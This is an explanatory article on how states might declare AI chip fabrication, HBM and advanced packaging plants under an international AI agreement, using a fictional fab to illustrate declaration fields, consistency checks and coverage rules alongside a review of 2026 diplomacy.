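# Declaring chip fabrication and advanced packaging capacity under an AI agreement

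## How AI chips are made and what a production declaration contains

A production declaration is a formal report in which a state lists the plants on its territory that make AI chips or their main parts, along with each plant's capacity and its output over a given period. AI chips, or accelerators, are processors specialised for the arithmetic used to train and run AI models. As of late 2026, no known agreement in force requires a state to make such a declaration. The idea comes from people who draft possible AI treaties, and they borrow much of it from nuclear safeguards, under which states report their nuclear plants and materials to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and let its inspectors check the reports.

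How chips are made determines what a state could sensibly report. A chip passes through several plants, often in several countries, and the unit of count changes at nearly every stage.

### From blank wafer to server

AI accelerators such as Nvidia's Blackwell line, launched in 2024, start as parts of blank wafers, which are polished silicon discs 300 millimetres across. Fabs, the plants that make chips on wafers, build up the circuits in layers. Their machines deposit a thin film, coat it with a light-sensitive chemical, print a pattern with a lithography scanner, etch along the pattern, and repeat. Leading-edge logic, meaning processors made with the most advanced processes in volume use, goes through dozens of these rounds. A wafer commonly spends three months or more in the fab, so many of the wafers that start in one quarter come out in the next. The usual measure of a fab's size is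 its wafer starts, the number of wafers that enter production in a month.

A tester then probes each circuit on the finished wafer, and a saw cuts the wafer into individual chips, called dies. From this point, output is counted in dies. AI dies are large, so a wafer holds only a few dozen, and the share that works is called the yield. The *Methodology* for chip component data from Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, gives typical yields of 50 to 85 percent for advanced processes, with larger dies at the lower end because a bigger area is more likely to contain a defect. The designer partly decides what counts as working, since a die with a small flaw can often be sold with the damaged part switched off. Testing and cutting take one to four weeks.

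Memory is made separately. Most AI chips have high-bandwidth memory (HBM) right beside the processor to feed it data quickly. A memory maker fabricates the memory dies on its own wafers in its own fabs, which again takes months, then stacks the dies, wires them together vertically and ships the finished stack. Each Blackwell accelerator uses eight stacks, according to the electronics trade site I-Connect007. The B200 version of Blackwell has 192 gigabytes of memory and the later B300 has 288, so each stack holds 24 gigabytes in the B200 and 36 in the B300. The number of stacks is therefore hard to interpret without their generation and size.

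Advanced packaging joins the processor dies and memory stacks into one unit with very dense connections. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that packages nearly all high-end accelerators, calls its version CoWoS, for chip on wafer on substrate. In a Blackwell, two compute dies and eight memory stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer full of fine wiring, which is mounted on a base that connects to a circuit board. Output at this stage is counted in packages, but the industry also states packaging capacity in wafers per month. These are interposer wafers, each of which yields several packages, so adding them to logic wafers gives a meaningless total.

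A failure at this stage is expensive because it scraps both the processor dies and the memory already attached to them. Epoch AI puts packaging yields at 95 to 99 percent for the mature variant of CoWoS and somewhat lower for the newer variant that Blackwell uses. Packaging, final assembly and final testing take about eight weeks, and Epoch AI assumes ten weeks between a finished logic wafer and the sale of the accelerator. Fabrication comes before those ten weeks, so silicon that enters a fab in January might reach a buyer in June.

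Server assembly is the last step and usually takes days or weeks. The unit of count changes again here, to modules, servers or racks. Nvidia's annual report for fiscal 2026 describes a liquid-cooled Blackwell system with 72 accelerators and 36 ordinary processors. By the figures above, one such system contains 144 compute dies and 576 memory stacks. According to AZ Big Media's *TSMC Arizona celebrates Blackwell production with NVIDIA CEO*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that these machines weigh two tons and have more than a million parts.

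### Who does what

Very few companies do more than one or two of these jobs. Nvidia and AMD design chips, order the manufacturing from others and sell the result. Google designs accelerators for its own data centers with help from Broadcom, and Amazon does the same with help from firms such as Marvell and Alchip. Foundries make chips to other companies' designs, and TSMC is the leading one. The main makers of HBM are SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

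TSMC does much of the packaging in its own plants, but specialist packaging firms also do some. TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #CoWoS* includes an announcement that TSMC will buy packaging and testing from one of these firms, Amkor, at a plant Amkor planned in Peoria, Arizona.

Toolmakers build the machines that all these firms use. The best known is ASML of the Netherlands, the only company that sells extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners, the most advanced kind. Scanners are only part of the equipment. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defines AI chip manufacturing equipment to include machines for lithography, deposition, etching, measurement, testing and advanced packaging, and leaves a fuller list to an annex.

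This division of labour crosses borders. In October 2025 Huang celebrated the first Blackwell wafer from TSMC's Arizona fab, but I-Connect007 noted that the chips would still travel to Taiwan for packaging. Under a system of production declarations, the same accelerator might appear as two dies in the American declaration, as eight memory stacks in South Korea's, and as one package in whatever arrangement covered Taiwan. All three entries would be correct, but they would describe the same accelerator, so whoever adds up the declarations has to know which stage each figure belongs to.

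### The fields of a declaration

Production declarations have no agreed form. The table below lists the fields a fairly full one could have, filled in for one quarter at a fictional logic fab called Northlake.

| Field | What the state reports | Northlake's entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Site | Address, coordinates, buildings | One fab, Building A |
| Owner | Owner and operator | Northlake Semiconductor, a foundry |
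| Process | Manufacturing process and type of product | 5-nanometre logic |
| Installed tools | Main machines by type and model | Four EUV scanners, with a list of other tools |
| Capacity | What the plant could make in the period | 30,000 wafers |
| Output by product | What it did make | 24,000 wafers: 6,000 of AI dies, 18,000 of phone processors |
| Yield | Share of dies that work | 42 of the 60 dies on each AI wafer, or 70 percent |
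| Stocks | Goods on hand at the start and the end | 30,000 working AI dies, then 42,000 |
| Shipments | Quantity, product and recipient | 240,000 AI dies to a packaging plant abroad |

The nanometre figure in a process name does not correspond to any particular measurement. Nvidia's B200 and B300, for example, are made on what TSMC markets as a 4-nanometre process, which Epoch AI places in TSMC's 5-nanometre family. A treaty that required declarations of "5-nanometre plants" would have to specify whether that includes plants using 4-nanometre processes.

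A declaration has to list output by product because a leading-edge fab mostly makes things other than AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest American designers of AI chips used only about a tenth of TSMC's advanced logic capacity in 2025. The mix of accelerators also matters because, as Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* explains, two accelerators can differ widely in how much memory, packaging and logic capacity each one uses, depending on die size, memory configuration and yield.

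A wafer count without a yield is consistent with a wide range of working dies. Northlake's 6,000 AI wafers have room for 360,000 dies, of which 180,000 would work at a yield of 50 percent and 306,000 at 85 percent. At the declared yield of 70 percent, 252,000 would work.

Stocks are difficult to declare because much of what a manufacturer holds is unfinished. At the end of January 2026, Nvidia reported $8.8 billion of work in process, the same amount of finished goods and $3.8 billion of raw materials. Epoch AI estimates that about 70 percent of the unfinished accelerators (range 55 to 82 percent) had already entered packaging and that the rest were still only logic dies. Earlier in production, according to *AI Capacity Constraints*, an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, TSMC keeps a "wafer bank" of part-processed wafers that need only a few last steps, and finishes them when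 the customer wants more chips. A form that covered only finished chips would miss all of this unfinished stock. It also matters which companies the state asks, because Google and Amazon leave manufacturing and packaging to outside partners, so their finished but unshipped chips do not appear on their own balance sheets.

The last few entries in the table should agree. Northlake began with 30,000 working AI dies, made 252,000 more and shipped 240,000, which leaves the 42,000 it declared. If each accelerator takes two dies and 95 percent of packages work, the packaging plant would make about 114,000 working accelerators from that shipment. The plant would have its own declaration.

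### Three documents it could be confused with

A chip inventory is a state's declared stock of AI chips, with their locations. The draft by Scher and colleagues would require each state to submit such an inventory within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days. It would cover chip clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s (the H100 is an older Nvidia accelerator that serves as a common unit) and list the chips' location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers. An inventory relates to a production declaration roughly as a bank balance relates to a record of deposits. A state can compile an inventory by locating existing chips, without inspecting any factories. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) mentions both self-reports with physical inspections and monitoring of the fabs as ways to locate chips at the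 outset.

A state's data-center declaration lists the buildings where chips run. Scher and colleagues would require every cluster above their threshold to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Chips are made elsewhere, so even a perfect list of data centers would omit those still in a warehouse or on a packaging line.

An export licence is a government's permission to transfer goods abroad. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to export the H20, an accelerator it had designed for the Chinese market under earlier export rules. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had already made 600,000 to 700,000 H20s that the restriction stopped it from selling in China. Records of granted licences would not include those chips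 while they were unsold, but production declarations would list them first as output and then as stock.

### Correctness and completeness

Inspectors can ask whether the entries in any declaration are true and whether anything that belongs in it is missing. In nuclear safeguards, these are called correctness and completeness. In its training material, the IAEA connects correctness with assurance that states have not diverted declared nuclear material, and completeness with assurance that they have no undeclared material.

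Suppose Northlake's manager reports 4,000 AI wafers for the quarter when the fab made 6,000. This error of correctness hides 84,000 working dies, enough for about 40,000 accelerators. The declaration itself can expose the error, because 4,000 wafers would yield 168,000 working dies. Adding the 30,000 already in stock gives 198,000, which is fewer than the 240,000 reported as shipped. Checking this arithmetic would catch an honest mistake, but a manager who was lying would also have to falsify the shipment figures, and the packaging plant's receipts would have to match them.

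Now suppose that every entry for Building A is true, but the declaration omits the company's second fab across town, Building B, which makes 9,000 AI wafers a quarter. This is an error of completeness. At the same yield, Building B produces 378,000 working dies a quarter, 50% more than Building A. An inspector could spend a month in Building A, count every wafer and check every ledger, and find nothing wrong.

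The IAEA began by verifying the correctness of a state's initial report, and for decades its inspectors concentrated on material at declared sites. Then it discovered undeclared material and activities at undeclared locations in some states that had full safeguards agreements. In 1993 it began a programme to strengthen its ability to verify that declarations were complete as well as correct, which led to a new model protocol in 1997 (IAEA, 2022). Even so, according to an article in the IAEA's *Bulletin*, nobody can deal with the problem of completeness effectively "without a high level of co-operation with the State".

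The two errors can overlap. If Northlake ran an extra batch of AI wafers at night in Building A and kept it out of the records, its declaration would give a false output figure and also omit an activity. The IAEA treats detecting undeclared production at declared facilities as a separate objective from detecting the diversion of declared material and detecting undeclared activities elsewhere in the state.

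Under nuclear rules, Building B could count as an undeclared facility even if it were not running. The IAEA's definition includes plants under construction and closed plants, if the state had a duty to report them. For a new nuclear plant, that duty now begins with the decision to build. Under the older rule, a state could wait until 180 days before nuclear material entered the plant. The drafters of a chip agreement would also have to choose when the duty begins. If they chose a late date, a state could construct Building B and fill it with tools before having to declare the building.

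## The argument for declaring production

It is easier to count AI chips at the plants that make them than to find them once buyers have spread them around the world. The case for production declarations builds on that idea in four steps:

1. Large-scale AI needs specialised chips.
2. New chips of this kind come from only a few plants.
3. Nobody could easily copy those plants in secret.
4. So if states truthfully declare what the plants make, the declared output limits how many new chips anyone can hide.

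The conclusion covers only new chips. Millions of AI chips already exist, and factory records that start in 2027 would have no entry for a chip bought in 2024.

Scher and colleagues rely on this reasoning in their draft treaty. They want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, until it is safe to do so, which they think could take decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition to enforce this. A much milder agreement, such as one that only required states to tell each other about large training runs, could use the same four steps.

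### Does large-scale AI need specialised chips?

Scher and colleagues think verification is practical because AI chips are expensive and specialised, and developers need thousands of them to work at the frontier. Their proposed treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations (FLOP) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

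An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40 percent of that. At this rate, 10^24 operations take about 29,000 chip-days, which is 29 days on 1,000 H100s or five years on 16. Sixteen H100s, the most the draft would allow in one place outside a monitored facility, cost about $500,000 in 2025. A laptop is roughly a thousand times slower than an H100, so the same run would take a million laptops about a month, even if someone could get them to work together.

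High-end gaming cards are a better substitute. Each can do a substantial fraction of an H100's arithmetic, but it has much less memory and slower links to other cards. It is fine for small jobs but awkward to use in a training run across thousands of processors.

Some AI chips are also made without the parts of the supply chain that inspectors would most like to watch. The first accelerator from the American company Groq had no HBM and was made in a 14-nanometre fab, several generations behind the leading edge. Another American company, Cerebras, sells a processor the size of a whole wafer, with fast memory on the silicon itself. If states declared only HBM plants and advanced packaging lines, they would miss both products. Declaring leading-edge fabs as well would cover the Cerebras processor, which TSMC makes on a 5-nanometre process, but not Groq's chip. Drafters could cover both by defining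 AI chips by what they can do, but they would then have to include many more fabs.

A harder problem is that algorithms keep needing less hardware. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the number of operations needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls to a third each year. If that continued, five or six H100s could do next year what 16 do today, two could do it the year after, and one could do it by the third year. Eventually consumer computers would become dangerous, and the drafters doubt that anyone could or should monitor them. Single inventions can also reduce the hardware needed suddenly. By one estimate they cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

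They propose restricting the research too. They concede that this is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to keep limits on hardware meaningful for decades. Without research restrictions, chip counts could still be useful for some years, depending on where the agreement started. If governments worry today about clusters of 100,000 H100s, it would take about eight years at the same rate of progress for 16 chips to do the same job. Progress might also slow under an agreement, though nobody knows by how much, because researchers found those efficiency gains in years when they had more and more chips to experiment with.

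### Do new chips come from only a few plants?

The supply chain is narrow. In 2025, TSMC had about 90 percent of the market for the most advanced logic chips. Most AI chips came from its 5-nanometre family of processes, which probably ran in only two or three plants. HBM has three main suppliers, and advanced packaging and EUV scanners each have one dominant company. TSMC's move into Arizona increases the number of sites but not the number of companies.

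Market shares can be falsely reassuring, though. The count of hidden chips depends on how many chips plants outside the agreement make, and in a market this large, even a tenth share is a large number.

AI chips also occupy only a small part of the fabs that can make them. A foundry that uses about a tenth of its advanced capacity for AI chips, roughly TSMC's position in 2025, could make about a tenth more AI dies by quietly moving another one percent of its advanced capacity over from phone processors, without building anything. The extra dies would still need memory and packaging, where AI takes up a much larger share of output and there is less other production to divert. This is a good reason to have declarations from memory and packaging plants as well as from logic fabs.

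China is the biggest exception to the claim that a few companies make everything. The Chinese foundry SMIC makes AI processors for Huawei without EUV scanners, and Chinese memory makers are working on HBM. On 20 November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that China was placing few orders for Nvidia's H200, the best accelerator it could buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own "chip stack". He thought the Chinese were "probably many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Bessent was defending American chip restrictions, so his estimate is not neutral. But even if he is right, a state can make up for slower domestic AI chips by using more of them.

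Scher and colleagues deal with this by making China a founding member, which would put its plants under the same monitoring as everyone else's. Without China, declarations by other states would put an upper bound only on the number of foreign chips that could have reached it.

The Chinese supply chain strengthens the case for declarations in one respect, because outsiders know far less about Chinese fabs than about TSMC. TSMC publishes accounts, sells to listed companies and buys from listed toolmakers, so outsiders can estimate much of its output without a treaty. Other states would therefore learn more from a truthful Chinese declaration than from a truthful one covering TSMC, although they would also find it harder to confirm that the Chinese declaration was truthful.

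### Could someone copy the plants in secret?

A leading-edge fab costs tens of billions of dollars and takes years to build. It needs hundreds of specialised machines, many of which come from a handful of suppliers. It also needs thousands of skilled staff and large amounts of electricity and very pure water. Once the fab is built, raising yields to a useful level takes months or years. Anyone doing this in secret would have to buy the machines without their makers noticing, or learn to build them.

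Some stages are easier to build in secret. A packaging plant is cheaper and simpler than a fab, and server assembly is easier still. But the argument holds as long as every AI chip must pass through at least one stage that nobody can hide. If a state built a secret packaging plant, it would still need logic dies. If these can come only from a declared fab, someone would have to take them from there and falsify the fab's figures to cover the gap.

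Because a fab is hard to copy, cheating inside a declared one is more attractive than building a secret one. A manager who runs undeclared wafers or underreports yield gets hidden dies without paying for a hidden fab. The difficulty of copying a fab is therefore useful mainly as a reason to focus inspections on declared fabs.

The difficulty may not last, either. Scher and colleagues expect supply-chain bottlenecks to become more likely to loosen the longer governments delay an agreement. If a country learned to make its own advanced scanners, for example, foreign toolmakers' sales records would no longer show how many fabs it could equip.

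### Old and smuggled chips

Scher and colleagues argue that the danger from unmonitored chips depends on their absolute number, whatever their share of the world's computing power. If a state hid 100,000 H100s before an agreement began, those chips would still matter even if newer ones soon made up nearly all of that power. At the speed assumed earlier, they would perform 10^24 operations in about seven hours, however many newer chips other countries had.

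Production declarations can make it harder for the hidden stock to grow. AI chips typically have a useful life of only a few years, so a stock that gets no new chips shrinks. But better algorithms let the remaining chips do more. If a quarter of the hidden chips failed each year, about 42,000 would be left after three years. If algorithms also became three times as efficient each year, those chips could do what 1.1 million could have done at the start. Waiting for old chips to wear out would work only if progress in algorithms slowed a great deal.

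The draft treaty has intelligence agencies and police look for existing chips through supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, power consumption, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, which one state can demand of another. Scher and colleagues do not think voluntary registration would be enough, because the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding chips. Old factory records could help by giving searchers a total number of chips to account for.

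Smuggled chips, by contrast, come from declared plants and appear correctly in the output figures, then disappear between the plant and the data center. In November 2026, the US government was investigating a business executive for possible chip smuggling, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. With a reliable production figure, inspectors could see that the world's chip inventories fell short of what the plants had shipped, but they would still have to find out who had the missing chips.

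When a company rents computing power from a data center abroad, no chips go missing. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of such rentals to access advanced AI chips. Production figures could not help enforce such a rule, because renting chips does not change how many exist.

### Article VI of the draft treaty

Article VI, the part of Scher and colleagues' draft that covers chip production, goes well beyond declarations. Monitoring would start at fabrication and continue through the later stages. A reasonable initial list of what to monitor would be HBM production, logic fabrication, packaging, testing and server assembly, plus key inputs such as EUV scanners. The aim is to bring every new chip under monitoring before anyone can divert it.

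Under Article VI, a plant would have to stop making AI chips if monitors could not adequately watch it, so its owner would lose that business until it let inspectors in. Under a system of declarations alone, a company might benefit from hiding its activities from inspectors, since they could not object to activities they did not know about.

The halt would also give a lot of power to whoever decided that a plant was impossible to monitor. In the draft, a technical body coordinates verification under an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. Each country would have reason to suspect the other of wanting to close a competitor's most profitable production line.

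Under the transfer rules, members could sell AI chips to one another with a presumption of approval. Sales of manufacturing equipment would get no such presumption, because a chip is useful for a few years while a fab can produce chips for many. The risk is that a state joins, buys the equipment, builds a complete supply chain and then withdraws. States outside the agreement could buy neither chips nor equipment, which would give them a reason to join.

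The article also leaves room for caps on annual output, which would give states a stronger reason to under-report. A state that made 1.1 million accelerators in a year would have no strong reason to lie if it only had to report the number, but under a cap of one million it would be admitting that it broke the treaty. Inspectors would need to be much more confident in the figures before anyone could enforce a cap.

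A total ban on new AI chips would make diversion even less likely. Inspectors would have to check that fabs were making only other products, but they would not have to track millions of accelerators. The ban would also prevent all the useful things people could do with those accelerators. Scher and colleagues allow production to continue for that reason, but they acknowledge that a country that abandoned the treaty could use its existing chips and fabs to resume quickly. They estimate that rebuilding might take a decade or more if the world had dismantled both.

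### Why count chips instead of looking for data centers?

Large data centers use so much power and cooling that satellite images and electricity records can reveal many of them. Scher and colleagues would use power monitoring as one of several methods. They think large secret state-run AI facilities probably do not exist yet, but that governments may start building them as they come to see AI as strategically important. A state could put such a facility underground or split it between several ordinary-looking sites, but would still need to fill it with chips.

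Finding the chips also makes other checks possible. With current technology, inspectors cannot verify what a chip is doing unless they know where it is and can get to it. Remote methods are at an early stage, and the owner of a chip that inspectors haven't found could defeat some of them by not updating its firmware.

Two other reports from 2025 put more weight on what happens after the chips have been found. Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent layers of verification for AI work that uses thousands of high-end chips. One is security features inside the chips, two are separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three depend on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. A cheater would have to defeat all six, though Baker and colleagues caution that much of the technology does not exist yet or has not been seriously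 tested. *Verification for International AI Governance*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, looks at several possible agreements and assumes that states may be highly motivated to cheat. It concludes that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology.

These approaches complement each other. A security feature or monitoring device can report only on a chip that has one, so it doesn't help with chips that inspectors don't know about. Production figures can suggest that such chips exist, but even a perfect count would not show whether a known chip was being used for a banned training run. A whistleblower could reveal hidden chips or banned training runs.

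Scher and colleagues propose introducing their treaty in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. Production declarations would suit an early stage because governments could exchange figures before agreeing to limit anything.

### Where diplomacy stands

Governments have not taken up the idea so far. The closest they came in 2026 was a declaration on AI supply chains by the United States and nine partners, and separate talks between the United States and China about AI risks.

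Ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026: the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Israel, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Australia. All ten belong to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on technology supply chains that began in December 2025. The full text, as reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), contains no commitment to report plants, capacity or output. Its definition of sensitive technologies includes components and "their means of production", which covers chip plants in general terms. But the signatories aim to keep these technologies away from hostile actors, so they may be reluctant to give rivals details of their fabs.

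The signatories also plan five working groups, one of them on supply-chain cooperation. Partners could use that group to exchange production figures, although the declaration does not propose this. Taiwan and the Netherlands, where TSMC and ASML are based, did not sign, and neither did China. Asked about the declaration, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that China opposed closed and exclusive groupings in AI, according to VOA (2026).

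The talks between Washington and Beijing have dealt mainly with accidents and misuse. On 20 September Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the American side kept chip export controls out of that discussion. Less than a week later, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the governments announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, and neither passage mentions chips. VOA noted that by mid-November the alert mechanism was not yet working.

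Chips were causing friction when President Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The American rule on remote access was three days old, and China's foreign and commerce ministries had both objected to it. Xi nevertheless called for the two countries to work together against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

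The meeting produced two results, both thin on detail. Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Then, on 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but he did not say what these would be or when negotiators would write them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). At the summit, he had said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

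No published text from these talks is known to mention reporting chip production. The guardrails are vague enough to include almost anything, but a duty to declare fabs would force both governments to discuss chip supply, which the Americans kept out of the September talks. In early December, Trump and Xi were due to meet again within days at the Group of 20 summit in Miami, for the fourth time that year, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

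## Which plants would be declared, and by whom

Before states could declare their chip plants, they would have to agree on what counts as one, and nobody has written that definition yet. Article VI of the draft by Scher and colleagues applies to plants "producing or potentially producing AI chips and relevant hardware" and leaves the details to an annex. Depending on how the annex defined "potentially", the article could cover a few dozen plants or several hundred.

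A reasonable definition would start with three classes of plant: leading-edge logic fabs, HBM lines and advanced packaging lines.

### Three classes of plant

The table lists the main sites that the leading companies had opened, were building or had announced by early 2026. Some, such as Amkor's in Peoria and SK Hynix's in West Lafayette, were not yet making anything.

| Class | Company | Main sites |
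| --- | --- | --- |
| Leading-edge logic | TSMC | Tainan, Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, Taiwan; Phoenix, Arizona |
| | Samsung | Hwaseong and Pyeongtaek, South Korea; Taylor, Texas |
| | Intel | Chandler, Arizona; Hillsboro, Oregon; Leixlip, Ireland |
| HBM | SK Hynix | Icheon and Cheongju, South Korea; West Lafayette, Indiana (packaging) |
| | Samsung | Hwaseong and Pyeongtaek (wafers) and Cheonan (stacking), South Korea |
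| | Micron | Hiroshima, Japan; Taichung, Taiwan; Singapore (stacking); Boise, Idaho |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Longtan, Zhunan, Taichung, Tainan and Chiayi, Taiwan |
| | Intel | Rio Rancho, New Mexico; Penang, Malaysia |
| | Samsung | Cheonan, South Korea |
| | ASE and its subsidiary SPIL | Kaohsiung and Taichung, Taiwan |
| | Amkor | Incheon, South Korea; Peoria, Arizona |

That makes about thirty entries. The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, so the number of chip sites is manageable, even though an entry like Tainan covers several very large buildings.

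Inspectors would learn from the logic fabs' declarations how many AI dies existed before packaging. Without those figures, they would miss dies in storage and any AI chip that needs neither HBM nor advanced packaging.

Memory makers often fabricate HBM wafers in one place and stack the dies in another. Both sites belong in a declaration, because a stacking line can use dies that have been stored for months.

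The memory figures are valuable mainly because they come from different companies than the logic figures. Northlake, the fictional fab from earlier, shipped 240,000 AI dies in a quarter. At two dies and eight memory stacks per accelerator, the packaging plant would need 960,000 stacks to use them all. Suppose the memory makers declare that they sent it 1.2 million. The extra 240,000 stacks would be enough for 30,000 more accelerators. They may be in storage, but the plant could also be getting dies from an undeclared fab, which Northlake's own figures would not show.

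TSMC's shipments offer another check on SK Hynix's output of its newest stacks. SK Hynix builds each stack of HBM4, the generation after the memory in Blackwell, on a bottom die that TSMC makes, so it cannot build more of these stacks than the number of dies TSMC ships.

Packaging determines how many accelerators the dies and stacks become. Northlake's 240,000 dies could go into 120,000 large accelerators or 240,000 smaller ones, and only the packager's declaration would show which. Declarations have to cover contract packagers too, because if states declared only the foundries' own packaging lines, any dies sent to ASE or Amkor would drop out of the figures once they left the foundry.

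Article VI also covers testing and server assembly. Independent test companies, such as King Yuan Electronics in Taiwan, handle other firms' AI chips but don't make any. They could report the chips they receive and ship instead of a capacity figure. Server assembly is easy to set up in a new building, so a list of assembly plants would need constant revision. The accelerators are finished by that stage and could be tracked through the chip inventory instead.

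### Listing plants by name, process or product

The simplest approach is to name every plant in an annex. If the treaty named TSMC's Tainan site, nobody could argue about whether it was covered. But the annex would be out of date as soon as someone built a new plant, and updating it might be slow. In the draft, a technical body proposes changes to technical definitions, and the United States and China can each veto them. In an emergency, the body's head can immediately change some of the treaty's limits for up to thirty days, but not the definition of a chip plant.

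A second option is to define plants by process. The duty to declare would then depend on what a plant can do, so an owner couldn't escape it by changing products. The rule would cover logic fabs at or beyond a given process generation. For HBM, it would cover lines that can make vertical connections through memory dies and stack them, and for packaging, lines that can join dies at very high density.

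The drawback of a process rule is that it can cover a great many plants. The only process threshold in the draft by Scher and colleagues is 28 nanometres, which they use to define advanced chips in general. If the same threshold determined which plants had to be declared, it would cover TSMC's joint ventures in Kumamoto, Japan, and Dresden, Germany, whose main customers make cars, cameras and industrial equipment. Those plants would have to complete a lot of paperwork, from which inspectors would learn very little about AI.

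The third option is to cover any plant that makes AI chips or their main parts. This fits the purpose of the agreement best, but it relies on the owner to say what the plant makes. An owner who claimed to make only phone processors would not have to declare the plant, and inspectors would have no figures to check the claim against.

A product rule also needs a definition of an AI chip, and the draft is a bit inconsistent on this point. In their notes on chip production, Scher and colleagues write that AI chips are, for now, easy to tell from phone chips by their large HBM capacity and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices, but their notes on definitions say that no bright line separates AI chips from other chips. Both statements are defensible, since a Blackwell is very different from a phone processor but a high-end gaming card is much harder to classify.

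The drafters avoid the problem for data centers by adding up the computing power of a whole cluster, whatever its chips were designed for, but a fab has no cluster to measure. The HBM test doesn't help much in a fab either, since nobody attaches the memory until packaging. An inspector at a logic fab would have to look for the memory connections in the chip's design.

The best rule would probably combine process and product. A plant would have to be declared if it could run one of the listed processes, or if it made AI chips or their main parts on any process. The declaration would give full figures for AI chips and a single total for everything else. States would still keep a list of named plants, but only to record which ones met the rule, so a new plant would have to be declared even before it was added to the list.

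### Hard cases

Northlake makes phone and AI processors on one process. Of its 24,000 wafers in the quarter, 6,000 were for AI. Under a pure product rule, it might declare only those 6,000, and it could drop out of the system in any quarter when it reported no AI wafers. The combined rule would keep Northlake in the system permanently and require it to declare the other 18,000 wafers as a single total. If phone wafers later fell to 12,000 while the fab stayed just as busy, inspectors would know to ask what had replaced them.

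The draft's definition of AI chips includes neural processing units (NPUs), and most new phone processors have an NPU as one block on the die. The definition also requires that a chip be designed "primarily" for AI, which should exclude phone processors. An annex would need to state this exclusion explicitly, because otherwise a lawyer could argue that a fab shipping hundreds of millions of phone processors is an AI chip plant.

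A memory fab can switch between HBM and ordinary DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones, because both start on much the same production line. Micron said in 2024 that its HBM took about three times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM of the same process generation. A company that makes more HBM therefore has to give up a good deal of other memory, and that loss would show in a fab's total output.

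The fab would have to declare that total along with its HBM wafers, and it would stay on the list in quarters when it made no HBM. A DRAM fab without the tools to make vertical connections could stay off the list until it installed them, because its dies cannot go into a stack. The stacking line is the better place to count, since ordinary DRAM never needs to go there.

A pilot line that is small by industry standards could still supply far more accelerators than the 16 H100s the draft treaty would leave unmonitored. A line running 500 AI wafers a month at Northlake's yield would produce 21,000 working dies a month, enough for about 10,000 accelerators after packaging losses. A pilot line can also lead to commercial production. The Japanese company Rapidus started one for 2-nanometre chips in Hokkaido in 2025 and aims to begin mass production there in 2027. Intel uses its Oregon site both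 to develop processes and to make its first products on them. An exemption for research would have to depend on what a line can make, because "research" describes the owner's intentions.

Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty would classify work that advances the fabrication of AI-relevant chips as restricted research, so the operator of a pilot line could have to answer to research inspectors as well as production inspectors.

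It is unclear when a plant under construction becomes "potentially producing". An empty building can't make anything, but the nuclear experience with late reporting suggests that states should declare plants well before the tools arrive. This would reveal little in most countries, as companies usually announce large fabs years ahead, often while asking for subsidies. Early entries would need a status and an expected opening date, because plans slip. When Intel announced its Ohio site in 2022, it expected production in 2025, but in 2025 it moved the date to 2030 or 2031.

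Idle lines should stay on the list. Article VI ends monitoring when an owner decommissions or repurposes a plant under satisfactory oversight, but it has no separate rule for a line that has merely stopped. "Decommission" also needs a careful definition. A 2013 nuclear agreement between the American and Taiwanese representative offices, which the White House sent to Congress in January 2014, defines it very broadly. The owner may close the plant, remove a minimum of nuclear material and keep watching the site, or may go as far as removing everything. A closed fab that still has its scanners should count as idle, since someone could restart it.

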